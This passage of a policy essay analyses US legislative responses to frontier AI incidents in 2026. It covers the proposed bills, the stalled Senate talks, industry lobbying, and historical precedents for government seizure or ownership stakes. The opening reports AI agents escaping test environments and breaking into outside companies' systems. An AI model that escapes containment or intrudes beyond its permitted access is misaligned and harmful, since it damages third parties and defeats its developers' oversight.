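The best-known accident happened while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one an unreleased prototype, could hack. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off. An agent (a program in which a model carries out tasks by itself) escaped from the closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked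 three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test connected to the internet.

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks. The Senate was on its summer recess at the time (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

After the Colonial shutdown in 2021, the pipeline security agency took 20 days to issue a binding directive, using a power Congress had given it 14 years earlier. No agency has a similar power over AI testing. On December 4, 2026, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, no federal rule required developers to report such breaches or contain the models they test. The Commerce Department had acted quickly against Anthropic in June, but its export controls govern who may use a model, so they don't help when a model breaks out of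 its developer's own test.

The Federal Trade Commission has authority over unfair and deceptive business conduct. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have caused it. Such an inquiry can end in a case against one company but doesn't create a duty for the others. In July the White House was also considering an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the securities industry's private supervisor, but in September it settled for the voluntary Accord.

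Most of the other signs that preceded law in the older cases are missing. Nobody outside Washington has set Congress a deadline the way Brussels set one for British banking. The government hasn't published evidence that its voluntary scheme is failing, and it keeps the testing framework secret. CAISI is still tiny. The Accord's signatories have added promises since the summer instead of dropping them. But the experts who raised the alarm haven't changed their minds, unlike the genetic engineers in 1977, and the largest developers have stopped opposing a federal law and started bargaining over its terms.

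### What the bills would do

Legislators introduced two bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI came forward. One, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The July breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

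The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, cited that week's escape as a reason to act. But Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer draft on June 4, before the escape. Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts this pattern, in which a crisis brings attention to a proposal that specialists have already prepared.

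In Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version, the main safeguard works in stages:

1. A new under secretary of commerce licenses private testing organisations.
2. Each of the very largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must hire one. The organisation judges continuously whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it.
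3. If the organisation concludes that a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
4. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding.
5. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

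The July version would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when a letter closed its two newest models on a legal basis the public never saw. Even under this clause, officials could have claimed that export controls rested on some other ground, so it would limit the use of export controls but not rule it out.

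Trahan revised the bill in November, but Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Two stronger proposals followed in early December. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Senator Mark Warner has used the same name for a different plan), and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The table compares these with a Senate draft from September, drawing on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

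| Proposal | Who tests | Power to stop a model | State laws | Republican authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private organisations | Emergency orders, in the July version | Only weaker ones give way | None on the revision |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Stronger ones survive | Maloy |
| MONITOR Act | Private organisations | No release without approval | Stronger ones survive | None |
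| Senate draft | Negotiators disagreed | Government can block a release, and the company can sue | Federal law overrides them | Thune and Cruz |

The bills also differ on whom developers would have to pay. The July FRONTIER Act relies on penalties paid to the government, up to $1 million per violation per day and ten times that for violating an emergency order. The SAFE draft would make developers liable to outsiders for unintended actions by their models, so a company in Hugging Face's position could presumably have sought damages from OpenAI.

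The SAFE draft is the only one of the three House and Schiff proposals that tries to control the speed of development. It would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of the three, but apart from an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to halt a model, most of it would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, CAISI's evaluators would arrive at frontier developers in about September 2028, and CAISI would need a far larger budget to put staff inside every one. The July FRONTIER Act would move faster on paper, with 180 days for its three main sets of rules.

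### Why the Senate talks stalled

The September draft had the most powerful sponsors. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They wanted to give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Stan reports that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

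Cruz controlled the committee's calendar. Before the August recess he cancelled a markup, a committee session to amend and vote on a bill, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On September 29 he and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. That day he also blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board, and Trump signed the Accord with six companies.

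Other pressures besides the disagreement over testing worked against a deal. On September 13 House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The next day Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. Democrats probably also had little reason to give up state laws in September if they expected to write the bill themselves in January. By early October they looked increasingly likely to win both chambers, and some feared that Republicans would use the lame-duck session to force through a bill of their own, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

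### Companies that ask for a law

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, Reuters reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already proposed mandatory third-party testing in June, and on September 12 he published an essay urging slower development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Trump replied by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

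American aviation companies asked for federal regulation in 1926 because they expected it to bring them passengers. Trump's question still reflects a fair suspicion that companies ask for laws they expect to live with comfortably.

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. He thought it put business interests ahead of safety and could forestall stronger regulation. His newsletter, Transformer, openly favours strict rules, but other safety advocates criticised the draft too.

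The cost comparison used earlier for voluntary promises also explains why a company might do this, since a weak law can forestall a strict one just as a promise can. Suppose a developer sees a 60 percent chance of a strict statute that would cost it $100 million, for an expected cost of $60 million. If a mild statute would cost it $40 million and rule out the strict one, the developer should lobby for the mild one.

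The companies may also have a better motive. Schiff argues that there is "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to last, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Anthropic gave the same reason when it dropped its pledge to pause. Both companies also endorsed the Illinois audit law while technology trade groups fought it. However, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from those endorsements that the companies didn't expect compliance to be onerous. A company's support for regulation in general is therefore weak evidence of its motives. Support for a power to block its own models, as in the SAFE draft, would be much stronger evidence.

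### Early law or late law

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who criticised the cancelled signing ceremony in May, warn that delay leads to panicked rules. Nixon's price controls and the second pipeline directive fit that warning. But Congress passed the steamboat law of 1852 quickly and still got the details right, which suggests that preparation matters more than timing. If so, the 2026 bills have already reduced the risk of panicked rules, even if none of them passes.

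Supporters of early law can answer that a finished draft gives nobody the power to act on the day of an accident. The pipeline case supports this, their best argument, because the agency there could act using authority it already had but had not used. The argument favors passing an emergency power soon, which is a smaller step than licensing every model.

David Sacks and his allies fear that voluntary review will harden into licensing and slow American developers down against China. The MONITOR Act is good evidence for the first fear. Six months after Trump's order disclaimed any mandatory licence, a senator proposed requiring approval before any advanced model reaches the market. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

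Frazier and Rozenshtein reply that defeating a formal process leaves the informal one in place, and in June the informal process gave developers no deadline or hearing to rely on. A statute like the July FRONTIER Act would provide both. Sacks's side can respond that emergency orders are rare, while a licensing office handles every model. If its testers can't keep up, developers will have to wait for approval. Chinese companies wouldn't face that wait, though China's own filing system also delays them, mostly over political content.

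Opponents of early legislation also have a point that lawmakers don't yet know enough. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach that the bill would probably have missed. Legislators who write details into a statute now may also guess wrongly about the next accident. Some bills allow for this by leaving details to regulators. The July FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the size thresholds by rule but not lower them, so a dangerous model from a small developer would stay outside the heavier duties.

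Delay has so far hurt opponents of regulation. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build models. The July bill narrowed the override to transparency, audits and incident reporting, and Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws. Transformer had predicted this in the spring, arguing that each new state law raises the minimum that safety campaigners will accept from Congress. The summer's incidents and the approaching election also contributed to this shift.

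Industry still wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, as saying of the three-year override that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### After the election

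Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure doesn't separate AI from data centers, and many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers. Less than a week after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers against data-center costs. Congress may find it easier to respond to public worry about AI with bills like this than with a law on frontier models.

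A September poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The same article reports that lawmakers still haven't agreed on which core ideas belong in a final bill, or on whether federal law should override state law.

The new majority also has to decide which committees and members will control the legislation. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. None had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A select committee on AI could get around the divided jurisdiction, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee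 again, has published her own framework. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, is drafting another testing and auditing bill and wants his Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends. Any bill that doesn't pass by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

Trump's veto is the largest obstacle. Ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Maloy's support for the SAFE draft is a start, but many more Republicans would have to join. Without another serious accident, Congress probably can't pass a law that Trump opposes.

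He might sign a modest statute. The Accord acknowledged that its steps could become law, and he could most easily accept a statute that codifies much of what the companies have already promised: published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says disclosure, transparency and auditing already have support from both the large developers and safety advocates. They are therefore more likely to appear in a federal statute in 2027 than licensing or limits on the pace of development. One researcher suggested to AP that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. Its listed aims include protecting children, holding down electricity costs and preventing censorship, but not testing dangerous models, so Congress could pass a deal on those terms and leave the voluntary arrangement unchanged.

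Democrats can investigate without Trump's signature. They have promised hearings and subpoenas starting in January, including on developers' disclosure of safety incidents. If the hearings show that companies hid breaches or broke the promises they made in September, Congress will have official evidence, which it lacked in 2026, that self-policing is failing.

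## When does a government take control instead of writing rules?

The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was a mild form of direct intervention. Officials restricted who could use two models, but they didn't tell Anthropic what to train, put anyone on its board or take over its computers. American governments have gone much further with other industries, and some writers expect them to do so with AI, though probably without buying or seizing a whole company.

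### The soft nationalization thesis

In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) argue that the United States will gradually gain control over frontier developers while leaving them in private hands. They expect private American companies to be the first to build AI that shifts the balance of power between countries. As models get better at hacking or guiding weapons, officials will treat them as a matter of national security. Because the government has long wanted to stay ahead of its rivals, it will want more say over what the companies build and who uses it, and it will add policy controls one by one as events seem to demand.

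They list thirteen groups of levers, from reporting duties and permanent government liaisons inside a company to licences for training runs, control over chips, board seats and outright purchase. Full ownership comes last because it would remove the competition that put American companies ahead, it would be very hard legally and financially, and officials could usually get what they need with weaker measures.

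The forecast that officials would seek control without ownership has held up well. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear technology, where the government wanted control over strategic uses but didn't need to own the physics. Mythos also raised officials' concern about hacking, as the thesis predicts.

Federal control has so far come in bursts, and some of it has ended, which fits less well with the idea that levers accumulate. President Trump cancelled compulsory reporting in January 2025, and no federal requirement has replaced it. The June 2026 export order lasted weeks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, security concerns rose sharply and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. The wish to stay ahead of China also counts against the thesis, because David Sacks and others used it to argue against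 even an optional review.

The thesis is also hard to prove wrong, because if a reporting rule counts as soft nationalization, almost any government activity confirms the forecast. A reader objected that most American industries are heavily regulated without anyone calling them partly nationalized, and one of the essay's writers agreed that the term fits some levers badly.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* offers a version that is easier to test. In its account, officials first gain visibility through mandatory reporting, then a say over releases, then close involvement in operations through classified work and priority access to hardware, and only after that does full nationalization become a serious option. In 2026 these stages came out of order. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, and the Commerce Department had blocked two models,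 while federal reporting was still voluntary. The article nevertheless concludes that soft nationalization is already under way and that the current dispute is over who may decide when a model is safe to release.

Beijing has much more power to direct companies, but according to The Cairo Review, it is unlikely to seize China's leading AI developers, partly because a takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs it needs.

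### The telephones in 1918

In June 1918 President Wilson asked Western Union, the telegraph company, to accept a wartime labour board's ruling on workers it had fired for joining a union. The company refused, and the telegraphers' union called a strike. Congress then gave the president power to take over the telegraph and telephone systems while the war lasted, in a resolution he signed on July 16. The telephone companies had not refused any request, but Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, had long wanted the government to own both systems, and at the end of July he took charge of the telephones as well.

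Little changed inside AT&T, which owned the Bell companies. Its managers kept running the network under a contract in which the government guaranteed its interest payments and usual dividends. But Burleson did control prices. He introduced a charge for connecting new customers and raised long-distance rates, and in June 1919 the Supreme Court held that the states couldn't stop him. He had more trouble with the staff. In April 1919 telephone operators in New England walked out over pay, and most of the region lost telephone service for several days until the operators won a raise.

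The government returned the network on July 31, 1919, more than eight months after the armistice, and the Treasury had to cover a deficit of roughly $13 million. A refused request had led to government control within weeks, with no general rule in between, but only because Congress passed a statute first.

### The steel mills in 1952

President Truman had no such statute. During the Korean War, a federal wage board recommended a raise for steelworkers, but the companies refused to pay it unless the government let them raise prices sharply. The union called a strike for April 9, 1952. The evening before, Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. He claimed that his general powers as president and commander in chief were enough, since a strike would endanger the troops.

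Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government, and the mills ran as before. The companies sued at once. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that this seizure rested on neither. The workers walked out, and the strike lasted 53 days. (Ten years later President Kennedy got steel companies to reverse a price rise without seizing anything.)

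Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president is strongest when acting with Congress's authorization and weakest when acting against its will. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a seizure power in labour disputes.

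A president who took over an AI developer would face the same test. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The remaining powers are narrower, though people disagree about how narrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they offer little beyond priority for government orders, and predicts that Washington will prefer willing partners. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points to the president's power to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A president who used that power to send most of the advanced chips to one project could produce something close to nationalization without taking over any company.

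The Selective Service Act of 1948 is closer to a true seizure power, because it still lets a president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for "articles or materials", so a developer would argue that a trained model is neither.

### What makes a developer hard to seize

Both takeovers depended on the existing managers and workers staying in their jobs. A mill under government control made the same steel as before, but an AI model goes out of date within months, so a government that wanted the best models would need the company to keep developing new ones.

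jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to explain why this is difficult. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that it exists in the judgement of particular people and teams and nobody has written it down. Those people can leave easily, since California doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, and many of them are already rich. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals on enormous pay packages and, in jhallard's view, still hadn't caught up by early 2026.

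The essay then describes an invented dispute in which officials force a developer to retrain a model that refuses military tasks. A few senior researchers resign, investors worry about further interference, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. In the end the government controls a company that has fallen behind. This is only a thought experiment, and someone who worked at such a company may overrate how special its staff are. But in the New England strike, operators with far less bargaining power than AI researchers forced a government department to give way.

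A government can force a developer to shut down a model more easily than it can force one to build a better model. Building a better model requires the cooperation of the developer's staff, whereas Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a letter. Coercion is therefore much more useful to a government that fears what a model can do than to one that wants the model for itself.

Price is another obstacle, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. In November, OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026), and Anthropic went public at almost $2 trillion. Buying both would cost well over a third of what the federal government spends in a year. Temporary control would be much cheaper, as in 1918, when the government paid to use the telephone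 network without buying it. Very strict rules could also lead to claims for compensation. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* explains that courts would weigh the economic damage, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

### What makes control hard to escape

A researcher can quit, but a company can't easily leave the country because it needs data centres, electricity and advanced chips on a scale that few other places offer. The Commerce Department can also restrict exports of the chips. In June the department barred a developer's foreign employees from using the company's newest models.

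Most developers also depend on a few American cloud companies, which have their own government contracts. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become something like regulators, because they host the models and can see problems early, as Amazon reportedly did in June. Officials who couldn't make a developer's staff cooperate could pressure its suppliers.

This kind of control has a drawback for Washington. Foreign customers who fear that officials may cut them off have a reason to choose open models, many of them Chinese, which nobody can switch off remotely.

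### Proposals for public stakes

Politicians in 2026 talked much more about owning part of the AI industry than about seizing it. The Trump administration had already taken stakes in 41 companies by December, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest stake was about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, for up to $8.9 billion. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that analysts consider the legal authority behind many of these deals untested.

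The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to how much control it has. At Intel, the US government agreed to take no board seat and to vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel, it holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some company decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let officials veto releases without a statute, a published standard or much money.

Sam Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials before the idea became public in June, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By July he was proposing that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to a US fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth about $62 billion at its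 November valuation.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares' votes to block decisions they thought would hurt the public. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the tax would apply above $200 million in annual sales, and the fund could never sell its shares.

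Sanders's office estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year, about $350 billion, would give every American more than $1,000. Since the fund couldn't sell shares, the money would have to come from company dividends, and he conceded that many AI companies aren't profitable. The plan is therefore more convincing as a way to gain control than as a source of income.

A developer might offer 5 percent to prevent the 50 percent tax. If the gift ruled out the tax, it would be worth making whenever the chance of the tax was above 10 percent. But Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and Trump could veto it in the next one, so the hope of official goodwill probably explains more of Altman's offer.

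Trump told reporters in June that a partnership between the public and the AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". In an interview published on October 1, he ruled out nationalizing the developers but said of taking stakes in them, "I might", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in that company. By December his interest had moved to the chipmaker Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia didn't need government aid.

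The Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics come from both parties. Sacks warned that public ownership would speed up the merging of corporate and government power. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect Sanders's tax to push companies abroad, although the bill has rules against that and moving would be hard. Lichtenberg objects that a stake in companies losing billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout.

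The most serious objection to government ownership is that the government also regulates these companies. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government in this position to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Suppose the government owned 5 percent of OpenAI and an export order cut the company's value by a tenth. Taxpayers would lose about $6 billion on paper, which would give officials a reason not to send the order. The same officials would have a reason to be strict with a rival in which the government held no stake. Even a small stake could therefore change the threat of regulation each developer faces without making either safer.

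### What would have to be true

To move straight from making requests to running a developer, a government would need legal authority before the dispute reached a crisis. Under *Youngstown*, a seizure without a statute would be very risky. Congress passed such a statute within a few weeks in 1918, during a world war and with a strike about to begin. Nationalization has already come up in the Senate, where a draft bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, mentions it as a possible step in connection with superintelligence.

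Officials would also have to need something that only one company could provide. In February 2026 the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, so it excluded the company and turned to others. If one developer got far ahead, or if the military came to depend on its models in wartime, exclusion would hurt the government more than the company. A general rule would also make less sense, because it would apply to only one company.

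A government that took control of a developer would need the staff to be willing to stay, unless it only wanted to stop a model. An order is enough for that, and the events of June showed that officials can issue one before any rule exists.

Trump already shows a preference for acting case by case. He said in the October interview that the Justice Department and the FBI were his guardrail for AI, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). A president who dislikes rules but is comfortable with prosecutions, export orders and share deals is more likely to skip the regulatory stage than one who wants a statute.

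A financial collapse could make most of these conditions unnecessary. In 2008 Congress authorised the bank bailout about two weeks after the Bush administration asked for it, and part of that money went to General Motors. The company was surviving on federal loans in 2009 when officials asked its chief executive to resign, and he did. The Treasury took about 61 percent of the company without having to seize it, because General Motors needed the money, and sold its last shares in 2013. Lichtenberg reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. A developer that could no longer pay for its computing power might accept board seats and government direction in return for a rescue.
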